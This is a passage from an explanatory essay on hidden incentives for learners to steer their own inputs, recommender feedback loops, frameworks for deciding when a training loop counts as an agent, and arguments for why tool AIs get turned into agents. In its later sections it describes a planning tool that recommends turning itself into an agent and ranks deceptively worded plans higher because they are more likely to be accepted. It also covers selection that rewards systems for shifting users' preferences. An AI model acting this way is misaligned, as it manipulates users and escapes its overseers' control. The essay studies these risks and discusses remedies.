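Researchers worried about this kind of selection before the theory of performative prediction appeared. In a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues warned that an outer loop could give a learner an incentive to change its own inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested the idea on deliberately tiny problems in a fuller version, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020).

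Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. The shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm reduces drivers' near misses. They focus on cases where it raises the algorithm's score in a way the designers did not intend. They call the incentive to cause the shift hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training.

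In the first test, a learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for the current round is always zero for both. Whenever the guess for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number is exactly zero in the next round. A learner can therefore accept a larger error now to make the next round easier. Ordinary training, which reduces only the current error, kept the guesses near zero and passed the test.

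Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly adjusted every learner's learning rate. They did not change the loss, and the outer loop ranked learners only by their loss in the last step of the interval. With large populations, the learners often failed the test by guessing above 0.5. A learner that happened to make its own task easier had smaller errors, so the outer loop copied it.

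The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, or betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. The learner's opponent is its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always defects therefore loses half a point per round, while one that always cooperates breaks even. The researchers set the learner to give future rewards no weight, so it should always have defected, and under ordinary training it did. With population-based training it often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the copying frequent.

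Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop favored cooperation partly by exploiting a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is already receiving the benefit when the outer loop compares scores. The outer loop's longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperation also appeared when the copying took place after every step.

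They tested the two explanations separately. A different outer loop, which added up rewards over an interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, which here averaged the rewards that followed each action, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs with no outer loop. This required carefully arranged starting conditions, without which the learner always defected.

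An outer loop is thus one way to expose the incentive, but the Q-learning runs show that it isn't the only one. In each failure, a procedure favours behaviour according to realized rewards that the learner's earlier behaviour helped to produce. This doesn't require planning. In the main version of the prisoner's dilemma test, the learner's entire policy was one adjustable number that set its probability of defecting, so it couldn't model the future. Whether the learners and outer loop together count as an agent is a separate question.

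### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next built a crude model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click and used its predictions to fill the top position. Users became more interested in whatever topic appeared there, and the types of user who liked the top article came to the site more often. The researchers ran 20 such recommenders at a time. In half of the comparison, an outer loop replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps, without adjusting any settings.

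The copying made predictions accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and sped up the change in who used the site. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

A more accurate recommender might shift its users more because it is better at finding what they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Above 60 percent accuracy, recommenders from the outer loop caused more shift than ordinary ones, but at low accuracy they caused less. The extra shift above 60 percent is what one would expect if selection had begun to reward changing the audience.

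We cannot learn from the simulation whether recommendations change real people's interests, because its designers wrote that effect into the rules. It can show only that selection strengthens an effect that already exists. Even this result depended on the parameters, and it held when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the audience changed faster than individual users' interests did.

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping. They rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that made its surroundings more favourable soon left them to a competitor. Because the outer loop compares learners with each other, this put learners that invested in the future at a disadvantage. In both small tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although learners in populations of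 ten still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time when the copying was most frequent.

On the simulated news site, swapping had no significant effect on how far the outer loop shifted users, and without the outer loop it mainly hampered learning. The researchers attribute this to the copies of the site drifting apart, so that swapping moved a recommender suited to one audience to another with different tastes. Real groups of users differ from the start, so swapping looks even less promising for a real recommender. A company could instead select models only on old data, but it would lose the information about people's reactions that live tests provide.

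### How large is the effect in practice?

Toy settings show that this kind of steering is possible, but they give little evidence of how large the effect would be. Krueger and colleagues designed the payoffs in their tests so that a learner could gain from changing its inputs. The video example also depends on its setup, since the gain from steering disappears if the variance doesn't depend on the prediction. In a real service, the gain depends on how strongly people react, whether their reaction improves the score, and whether the outer loop waits long enough to measure it.

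Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report evidence on people's reactions from a web search experiment, in which consistently ranking the first result lower changed its traffic by as much as 66 percent. They use the figure to estimate performative power, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause with the actions available to it. Suppose a shopping-comparison site gets 80 percent of its referrals from one search engine, and 70 percent of those arrive while the site ranks first or second. Allowing for a smaller effect in second place, they calculate that the search engine can influence about 30 percent of the site's traffic.

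Performative power limits what a firm can gain by steering people's behavior, and a firm with none can only track what people do. A large value means that an outer loop could exploit this power, not that one has. In the search experiment, people decided which results to move.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) addresses the question more directly, with a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in 2022, the platform's recommender boosted videos in its rankings in which 28 celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. The boost applied to a random tenth of users between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user once one of these videos had appeared in their feed.

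Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, but late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher. Over those eight weeks, the share of game videos in the feed was about 4 percent larger than in the comparison group, and the share of book videos was 2.4 percent smaller.

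Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, which left it with little data that could reveal the mistake. The boosted reminder videos supplied that data, and the recommender's later choices changed accordingly. On this account, the loop was responding to a taste that people already had, even though the result was the opposite of the campaign's goal.

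The experiment randomized the reminders but not the retraining, so the role of the recommender is an inference. The changes spread to related categories and lasted after the boost ended, which supports that inference. But users watched a larger share of what the platform offered them in almost every category. Better matching could explain that, but so could a real change in taste or a campaign that worked as an advertisement for celebrities. To separate these explanations, the platform would have to keep the reminder data out of retraining for a random half of the users who saw the reminders.

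Language models also learn from data that earlier models have influenced, but recent studies mostly concern drift rather than steering. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) examined models trained repeatedly on generated text and found that political bias could grow, shrink or reverse, depending on which way the human-written data leaned. The loop doesn't push consistently toward any one outcome, because its direction depends so much on that data. Hardt's analysis supports this, since the first model's influence fades when there is enough real data.

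People who use language models also adapt. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats a conversation as a two-sided system. A small change in a user's first prompt alters the reply, which alters the next prompt, and the differences can grow. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the theory to language-model systems that learn from their own deployment, where errors in estimating one model carry over into the data for the next. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) offers a way to measure how far real prompts have moved from a model's training data. The model may not have caused this shift, because new users with different needs would also produce it.

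To detect steering, a developer could choose among the same candidate models twice, once by their scores on stored conversations and once by their scores after weeks of live use, then check whether the models chosen on live use had changed their users more than the others had. A language model can also learn to please whoever grades it, a related problem that can arise even when no user's behaviour changes.

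## When does a loop count as an agent rather than a tool?

Krueger and colleagues' learners could not plan ahead, but when combined with an outer loop they often behaved as though they were investing in later rounds. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents doesn't settle whether the learner and loop together are an agent, because he was describing a single calculation with one final step. Later writers have proposed tests that apply to whole systems, but the result for a loop often depends on what the tester counts as part of the system.

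### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit fits this definition because it would change them on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. To separate agency from an accidental fit, the paper uses the example of a rock that happens to block a pipe as well as a plug would. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

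The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended 75 percent of the time and slips the other way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that heads left gets it with probability 0.30. If a researcher makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75 percent of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has learned about the ice will now head left in order to slide right, while a clockwork mouse built to turn right will still turn right.

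In simplified form, the test has five steps:

1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Change one of the rules that connect them, such as how often the mouse slips, and hold the other rules fixed.
3. Let the system experience the change over many trials, until its behaviour settles.
4. Compare its new policy with its old one.
5. Cut the action off from its effects, for instance by placing the mouse in a random square whichever way it turns, and repeat the change. An agent now has no reason to respond.

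A similar intervention reveals the agent's goal. If a researcher hands out the cheese by lottery, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no further reason to adjust to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that their full procedure correctly identifies the agents in a system and their goals, assuming, among other things, that agents always choose optimally and never switch policies without a reason.

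### The molecule program under the causal test

Suppose the chemist's supplier starts delivering a variant of the enzyme she is studying. Compounds with a certain ring structure bound best to the old enzyme but bind poorly to the variant. In version A, the program scores compounds with a simulation of the old enzyme, so its ranked list stays the same until the chemist sees the bad results and intervenes. In version B, the poor measurements enter the training data, the retrained model lowers its predictions for ring compounds, and the robots start making other compounds. Version C can do all this and also rewrite its score, perhaps by adding a penalty for the ring.

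Only versions B and C adapt to changed laboratory results. But version A also passes the causal test if we take the outcome to be the computed score instead of the laboratory measurement. REINVENT's generator adapted in this way when Loeffler and colleagues changed its scoring function. The generator and its training procedure together are therefore an agent with respect to the score, even though Karnofsky would call the program a tool. His distinction depends on whether an answer takes effect without a person, and the causal test depends on whether the system adjusts its answers to their effects. Even SAGA's autopilot mode relies on computed scores, so a change in real bacteria would not alter its choices until somebody gave it the new results.

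Version B does less well on step 5. If the robots ignored the program's list and kept testing one fixed set of compounds, some with the ring, the measurements would still reflect the new enzyme. The retrained model would therefore still change its list, even though the list no longer affected anything. Kenton and colleagues exclude such pointless changes by assumption, so a real retraining loop can fit their informal definition without meeting every condition of the formal one.

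The informal definition also covers loops that only track people's behavior. If each predicted minute in the video service example had added 0.7 minutes of viewing instead of 0.5, plain retraining would have settled at about 33 minutes instead of 20. The loop's policy therefore depends on how strongly its predictions affect viewers, even though the loop never chooses a prediction because of that effect.

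Kenton and colleagues discuss a related case, a recommender that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of its user. Earlier researchers had argued that such a system has no incentive to change the user's opinions, since it doesn't optimize real clicks. Kenton and colleagues replied that engineers usually build the user model from past clicks, so if people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would change, and the recommender's policy would change with it. They interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user. The video service example suggests a more cautious reading, that such adaptation is necessary for steering people but doesn't prove that steering is happening.

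### Four conditions and a choice of frame

The causal test also depends on which variables the tester includes. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. If the model of the situation includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, their procedure identifies the blueprint as the decision. If the tester leaves out the blueprint, the procedure identifies the thermometer itself as a decision aimed at accurate readings. Someone still decided to make that kind of thermometer, but the smaller model doesn't show who.

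Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this point to agency in general. They start from four conditions and argue that each one requires a choice by the observer:

- **Boundary.** An agent must be distinct from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Version B's robots are equally ambiguous, since they could be the program's hands or the laboratory's equipment.
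- **Source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues rely here on the causal test, whose result depends on the variables. A model of version B that omitted the chemist's settings would make the program the source of every choice.
- **Goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. To exclude such trivial goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as counting only goals that help to predict the system.
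- **Adaptive choice.** A fixed rule produces different outputs for different inputs, although the rule stays the same. One observer may call this adaptation, while another may reserve the word for changes in the rule.

A reference frame is a set of commitments on all four points. Agency requires all four conditions, and each depends on a commitment that Abel and colleagues consider arbitrary. They conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

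Enactivists, who supplied most of these conditions, disagree about the first. They ground agency in the biological organization of living things. Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that, on their view, an agent must establish its own boundary and an observer cannot do so for it. A living cell arguably does this by maintaining its membrane. Nothing comparable separates a molecule program from the laboratory's other software, so enactivists would probably deny that the program is an agent, as two of them have done for current language models. Their objection makes the frame less arbitrary for cells, but it doesn't give engineers a boundary to use for a loop.

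### Three boundaries around the same loop

The choice of boundary has large effects on the three versions of the molecule program:

| Boundary encloses | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model, with its weights fixed | Policy stays fixed | Policy stays fixed | Policy stays fixed, though replies vary with the input |
| The model, its scaffold and any retraining | Adapts to a new score but not to new laboratory results | Adapts its choice of compounds | Adapts its choice of compounds and its score |
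| All of this and the chemist | A person using a tool | A team using an automated laboratory | A team delegating much of its research |

Kenton and colleagues reach the verdict in the top row for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the learned policy won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

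Language models complicate this verdict. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model adjusts its replies to the conversation so far without changing its weights. In autoresearch, the agent can adjust to the results of earlier experiments in the same way. If a user moved the project to a computer with half the memory, some edits that used to work would fail, and the agent could read the results and try others. It would adapt without retraining, provided the boundary included the files and logs that its scaffold lets it read.

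Engineers often draw the middle boundary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a language model together with the software that lets it plan and act in a repeating loop. This definition is convenient for people who have to secure the software, but it leaves the operator outside the system. A study of who directs the loop needs a boundary that includes them.

### When the boundary includes the operator

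If the system's boundary includes the chemist, the system is an organization. The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that firms, courts and states can be agents in their own right. He says an agent must represent how things are, represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three requirements. A drug company could meet them with its test results, research plan and laboratories.

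List argues for taking this literally. Economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without attributing goals to them. He reasons that if a property is indispensable for explaining something's behaviour, we have provisional grounds for believing that the thing really has it. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't count as an agent, because calling them one would explain nothing more about them.

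List also describes group agents as a special case of AI that runs on social hardware instead of electronics. On this view, the company that owns version B is one agent with both human and electronic parts. But List notes that people typically constitute a group agent, whereas they only cause an AI system by designing it and switching it on. A company cannot act unless some of its members do, while an AI system can run with little or no human input. The chemist in version A is part of what acts, because no compound reaches the laboratory without her choice. In version C, if she only starts the program and reads the final results, she is closer to being a cause of most of its choices than a part of what makes them.

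Fourie reviews an objection to the idea that groups can act. The philosopher Velasquez held that a corporation's actions always originate in its members and that groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense. If he is right, the widest boundary contains a chemist and her equipment but no third agent. But his reason is that literal intentions require a conscious mind, so anyone who denies on this ground that the company has intentions must also deny that the program has them, unless the program is conscious. The causal test avoids this dispute because it requires only adaptation.

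The test has difficulty telling a person and a program apart when they work together. Kenton and colleagues applied their procedure to a human and a robot with a shared goal, where only the human knows her preferences and the robot has to infer them from her behaviour. The procedure attributed every decision to a single agent, which they regard as a mistake. It groups decisions by the goals they serve, so a chemist and a program with exactly the same goal would also count as one agent, whichever of them made the decisions.

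### Thermostats and other weak cases

A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off, even when nobody is home. Abel and colleagues use it as an example because it can meet all four of their conditions for agency in a suitable frame. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also includes rule-based automation among systems with agentic loops. If thermostats are agents, calling a drug-design loop an agent conveys very little.

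The causal test excludes a thermostat by itself. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on in the cold and make the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat passes only in combination with the process that created it. Version B could adapt to a comparable fault. If two bottles were swapped, so that the robots made compound X when the program ordered Y and Y when it ordered X, the model would learn from the measurements to order Y to get X's properties.

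Miehling and colleagues build a scale of functional agency on this difference. Functional agency requires a system to choose actions that serve an objective, model how those actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat does only the first, in the simplest possible way. A robotic gripper that updates its grasp after successes and failures does all three, and so does version B. Humans rank highest because they can also discard a whole strategy. Version C has some of this ability because it can replace the score that guides its search.

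*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) instead distinguishes between executing a policy and generating one. One of Foster's examples is a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a state an engineer has specified. It runs unattended but applies corrections that somebody wrote in advance. An adaptive controller goes a little further and adjusts numbers within a fixed formula. Version B resembles the controller, because it tunes a model within a procedure the chemist laid out. Version C writes new scoring code in response to its results, so it generates part of its policy as it runs. Foster acknowledges that learning systems complicate the distinction, because training can produce behaviour nobody anticipated, yet a trained model is itself a fixed function.

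### Which part adapts when the person does nothing?

If whether a loop counts as an agent always depends on a frame of reference, there may be no fact about agency to discover. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about goals. It criticizes *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which scores a system by how well its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it is optimizing a particular goal. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese, but a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Random wandering would then look the same as pursuit of the black hole.

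Their more practical objection is that behaviour doesn't settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Similarly, Version B's behaviour would fit both "inhibit the enzyme" and "produce high readings in this test" until it encountered a compound that did only one of them. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show how well a formal model fits a system, and nothing more objective.

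A question can be useful even when its answer depends on a frame of reference. A car's speed depends on whether it is measured from the road or from another car, but speed limits work because everyone measures from the road. Abel and colleagues know of no agreed equivalent for agency, and they list the choice of frame as an open problem. For a loop that a person is supposed to direct, though, the purpose of the inquiry suggests a frame, because we want to know which part adapts when the person does nothing.

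The causal test can show whether the chemist or the program is adapting, because it changes one rule while holding the others fixed, and the chemist's behaviour can be one of those held fixed. Suppose the new enzyme arrives while she is on a two-week holiday, and she has told a colleague to approve whatever comes first on the list and change no settings. In version A, ring compounds stay at the top and the colleague keeps ordering them, so the adaptation must have come from the chemist. In version B, the robots move on to other compounds without her. The laboratory could also run the reverse experiment, freezing the program's learning and letting the chemist respond.

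Freezing one part of a system at a time can show which parts respond to the environment themselves and which only follow another part. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design in reinforcement learning in which an "actor" chooses actions using the rewards predicted by a "critic". When the environment changes, both change their behaviour. If a researcher freezes the critic, the actor stops responding to the environment, but the critic still responds when the actor is frozen. A chemist who always follows the program's recommendations is in the actor's position. She appears to respond to changes in the enzyme, but her decisions change only because the recommendations do.

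With this approach, an observer still has to choose which change to make and how long the person should do nothing. Version B could handle a new enzyme within weeks, but it would need new instructions if the company moved to a different disease, no matter how long it ran. The change must also alter what the system's actions achieve, as rewiring the heater does, because even a thermostat responds when a window opens and nobody intervenes.

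Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate a further problem with the example of two mice that each react to what they expect the other to do. The calculations needed to model such a pair grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A chemist and her program also react to each other, so an experiment that freezes one of them leaves out part of how they normally work. Even so, two observers who disagree about whether version B is "really" an agent could agree on this experiment and would get the same result.

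### Adapting means and choosing ends

A system that adapts without human input may still be pursuing a goal that a person set. Miehling and colleagues define functional agency as autonomy in means, such as finding a new route to a specified objective. They treat autonomy in ends, the ability to generate one's own goals, as a stronger condition. Version B adapts only its means, because the chemist chose the properties it optimizes. Version C is harder to classify because its score is a means of satisfying the chemist's request but also the end that its optimizer pursues.

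Miehling and colleagues describe how this layering can give a system more autonomy than its parts have. When one AI agent divides a task and assigns part of it to another, each agent chooses only how to pursue its goal, but together they set some of their own goals. As the chain of assignments lengthens, the person's original request constrains each intermediate goal less. SAGA's planner and optimizer form a short chain of this kind.

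The causal test can also help separate means from ends here, in the same way that it showed the mouse's position to be only a means. Suppose new experiments show that high-scoring compounds no longer help against the disease. Version B would keep maximizing the score, so in practice the score is its end, whatever the chemist intended. If version C receives the evidence and rewrites the score, it was treating the score as a means. If it keeps the score anyway, an objective it wrote to serve the chemist's purposes has become an end in itself. In either case, the original request stays in place, and version C would keep working on the disease even if the company abandoned it, until somebody intervened.

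A system with its own ends can still be under someone's authority. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, classifies agents by whether anyone holds a mandate over them, meaning a revocable authorization to act on that person's behalf. An agent under a mandate is delegated, and one without a mandate is autonomous, even if a human wrote its goal. Assuming Version C meets Ferreira's minimum requirements for agency, it is therefore a delegated agent for as long as the chemist can withdraw its authorization. Ferreira distinguishes the power to revoke a mandate from the power to switch a system off, which belongs to the system's owner. If an outside company ran the robots, it could stop them at any time but would have no say in what the chemist had authorized them to make.

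## Why would tools be turned into agents, and how strong is the argument?

A chemist who can revoke her program's authorization may choose instead to let the program do more. Writers on AI have given four reasons to expect such choices. The economic argument is that people slow a process down when they approve each step. The learning argument is that a system learns more if it can choose what to try. The planning argument is that a tool that searches for the best plan may recommend its own conversion into an agent. The execution argument is that a user can create an agent simply by running a tool's output in a loop. The first two arguments are about what people want from their software, although the best-known essays on the subject describe tools as "wanting" to be agents.

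### The cost of waiting for a person

The essayist Gwern uses Amdahl's law to make the economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The law is a rule from computer engineering about how much a process speeds up when one of its steps gets faster. If a step takes a fraction f of the total time, eliminating it multiplies the speed of the process by 1/(1 − f). Eliminating a step that takes 10 percent of the time raises output by about 11 percent. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, removing the human doubles the program's speed.

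Suppose a person reviews each result in an automation loop before the next experiment begins. The formula then simplifies to:

`speed-up from removing the review = 1 + (review time ÷ experiment time)`

| Length of experiment | Cycle with a 10-minute review | Cycle without review | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 days and 10 minutes | 10 days | 1.0007 times |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 times |
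| 30 seconds | 10.5 minutes | 30 seconds | 21 times |

A run in autoresearch takes five minutes, while a bench cycle in the aptamer search took about ten days. Speed therefore gives an engineer who tunes training code a strong reason to stop reviewing each result, but gives a laboratory with slow experiments hardly any. The reason grows stronger as equipment gets faster. If the engineer spends ten minutes reviewing each result, new computers that cut the experiment from five minutes to 30 seconds shorten the whole cycle only from 15 minutes to 10.5, so she gets most of their benefit only if she stops reviewing.

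Gwern adds that the gain in speed may justify replacing a person with a program that is worse in other respects. To break even, an unreviewed cycle has to be only a third as useful as a reviewed one when experiments take five minutes, and about 5 percent as useful when they take 30 seconds. This calculation counts a bad result only as wasted time. If one bad result could wreck a robot or release a toxic gas, the harm might outweigh the benefit of all the extra cycles.

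The figures in the table also depend on the machine sitting idle during the review. If it runs the next five-minute experiment while the engineer reads the last result, the loop completes one experiment every ten minutes, and removing her doubles its speed instead of tripling it. If she instead spends ten minutes reviewing each batch of 20 results, she adds only 30 seconds per experiment, and removing her makes the loop 10 percent faster. A company can recover most of the lost speed and keep its reviewer, but she gives each result less attention and can no longer stop the next experiment from starting.

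Other tasks leave no time for review. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of driverless cars, which must avoid accidents in less time than it takes to consult a human controller. A company that wants such a car has to let it decide how to avoid an accident.

People also make mistakes, as Gwern illustrates with "advanced chess", in which teams of humans and chess programs compete. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players, not all of them grandmasters, left most of the play to programs and picked among the suggested moves. From about 2007, wins increasingly came from errors by the opposing human, sometimes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves before the game.

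Chess programs could overtake their human partners so completely because the rules of chess define winning exactly. Removing people from a chess team therefore eliminates their errors and loses little. In the battery project, removing people would also have eliminated the check that revealed the compound's poor reversibility.

Gwern's last economic point is that people usually want an outcome, and advice is only a substitute for it. A driver wants directions only in order to arrive, and would prefer not to drive at all. YouTube, for example, gained by moving from predicting what its users would watch towards influencing it. It replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one based on REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that also takes account of a recommendation's later effects. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the work's lead author called this YouTube's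 largest single launch improvement in two years, and said the system could "lead the users toward a different state".

Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, may belong to such a loop. Gwern presumes that Google constantly tests versions of it on users to get them to use it more. Drivers' reactions then help select the next version, though each driver can still reject a route. In the terms used here, the driver directs a tool that Google adjusts by directing an outer loop.

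The economic argument applies directly to narrow optimizers, even a program that can only score molecules, because the formula contains only the lengths of two steps. But the argument predicts pressure to adopt agents, and Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop adoption.

### Learning by choosing what to try

Gwern's other argument would hold even if human review took no time. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, whereas an agent can look for the data it needs. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 possible doses at which a compound stops bacteria from growing. She would need on the order of a thousand tests if she picked doses at random, but only ten if she always tested the middle of the remaining range and the tests were reliable. For toy problems like this one, the number of examples needed to reach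 an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε with random data, but only in proportion to log(1/ε) with well-chosen data.

A system can make similar choices about how long to compute on a hard question, which examples to learn from and how to design its own network. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that were not in those records. Programs that learn only from such records can fail against strategies so poor that people never play them.

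Gwern also offers a proof, described in the essay as trivial, that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can limit itself to communicating its answers, and it can do better by taking other actions when they help.

The proof assumes, as Gwern states, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it works for long enough that the gains from exploring make up for the losses. Suppose version B can test a familiar family of compounds, in which 30 percent of tests succeed, or a new family. There is a 20 percent chance that tests of the new family succeed 60 percent of the time, and otherwise they never succeed. Assume five tests are enough to find out which is true.

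With a budget of ten tests, staying with the familiar family yields three successes on average, while exploring first yields 2.4. With a budget of 100, staying yields 30 and exploring yields 34.8. An agent that knew these odds would explore only with the larger budget, so it would never do worse than the tool, but one still learning when exploration helps could do worse for some time. Gwern also acknowledges that systems with more choices are harder to build, can need much more computation to train, and may use up data learning how to choose.

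The proof covers what an agent can achieve when it acts well, but not the harm it might do when it acts badly. If a tool wrongly rates a compound as safe, it only displays the wrong rating, while an agent may also order the compound.

Most of Gwern's examples also involve little authority over the outside world. A program that picks its own training examples needs no permission to run a laboratory, and REINVENT's generator learns from rewards without acting outside the computer. The learning argument applies to narrow optimizers, and it gives the chemist a reason to let version B choose its experiments. But it doesn't show that a program needs control over everything else to get this benefit.

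### How much of the ability comes from acting?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, questions whether more agentic systems must be more intelligent. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares intelligence to physical strength. He could never match a strongwoman who can carry 300 kilograms for 24 metres, but he could outlift her by driving a forklift. The strength then belongs to the driver and machine together. He sees language models the same way, because their training, which consists mostly of predicting how a text continues, produces a general problem-solver without goals of its own. Either a person or another AI system can drive it.

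Barak replies to Gwern that tools and agents specialize, though he doesn't deny that people will build agents or that agents are useful. A model that learns by predicting a fixed collection of text can take trillions of learning steps, which a system could never complete if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. A small additional component can then direct the model towards a goal. Barak put the prediction stage's share of computation at more than 99.9 percent.

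That figure is out of date for some recent models. The coding company Cursor built Composer 1.5 by applying 20 times as much reinforcement learning as before to the same pretrained model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the model used more computation after pretraining than during it. For Composer 2.5, Cursor said that 85 percent of the computation went into additional training and reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a similar shift across leading models, which developers had improved mainly by scaling up prediction until 2023.

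Part of Barak's argument still holds despite this shift. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Sasha Rush reported that a model that was better at prediction also performed better after reinforcement learning. Training on prediction therefore still matters, even if developers now devote more computation to reinforcement learning. Each stage's share of computation also doesn't show which stage produced a given ability, since one stage may teach the model more than another with the same amount of computation.

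REINVENT divides the work similarly. Its prior supplies the chemical knowledge and the score sets the goal, so a chemist can use the same knowledge for a different target by changing the score.

### A plan that uses the planner

The planning argument comes from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*. It concerns a tool more capable than any molecule designer, and it runs as follows:

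1. A person asks the tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources she controls.
2. A good plan uses those resources as effectively as possible.
3. One of the resources is the tool itself, which may be better than anything else she has at getting things done.
4. For many goals, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

The plan need not be this explicit. Armstrong suggests that carrying it out could copy the tool's software into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

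One commenter objected that a system capable of devising such a plan is already an agent by definition. Armstrong replied that it might only be listing plans in order of quality, with this one at the top. His reply works if an agent is a system that carries out its choices, as in Karnofsky's definition, because a program that ranks plans leaves it to a person to act. The objection is stronger if planning over a wide enough range of options counts as agency, but then the dispute is about the word. The practical danger in Armstrong's example is that somebody might carry out the top-ranked plan.

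Armstrong also explains how deception could arise without any intention to deceive. Suppose the tool ranks plans by how likely they are to succeed once people see them. A plan openly described as a request for agency and resources might fail because someone objects. The same plan described as "How to give everyone a hug and a pony" might be accepted, so the tool ranks it higher.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposes to remedy this by scoring advice according to what would happen if people followed it. Suppose an honest plan would produce a benefit of 10 and has a 50 percent chance of acceptance, while a misleading one would produce 8 and has a 90 percent chance. If rejected plans produce nothing, the expected benefits are 5 and 7.2, so a tool that maximizes expected benefit selects the misleading plan. A tool that scores each plan as if people had accepted it compares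 10 with 8 and selects the honest one. Under this method, making a plan more persuasive does not raise its score.

The remedy would still allow the tool to openly recommend being turned into an agent, if that really was the best plan. Drexler also warns that companies competing for customers may favour systems whose advice is appealing instead of useful. That would bring back the problem the scoring rule had removed.

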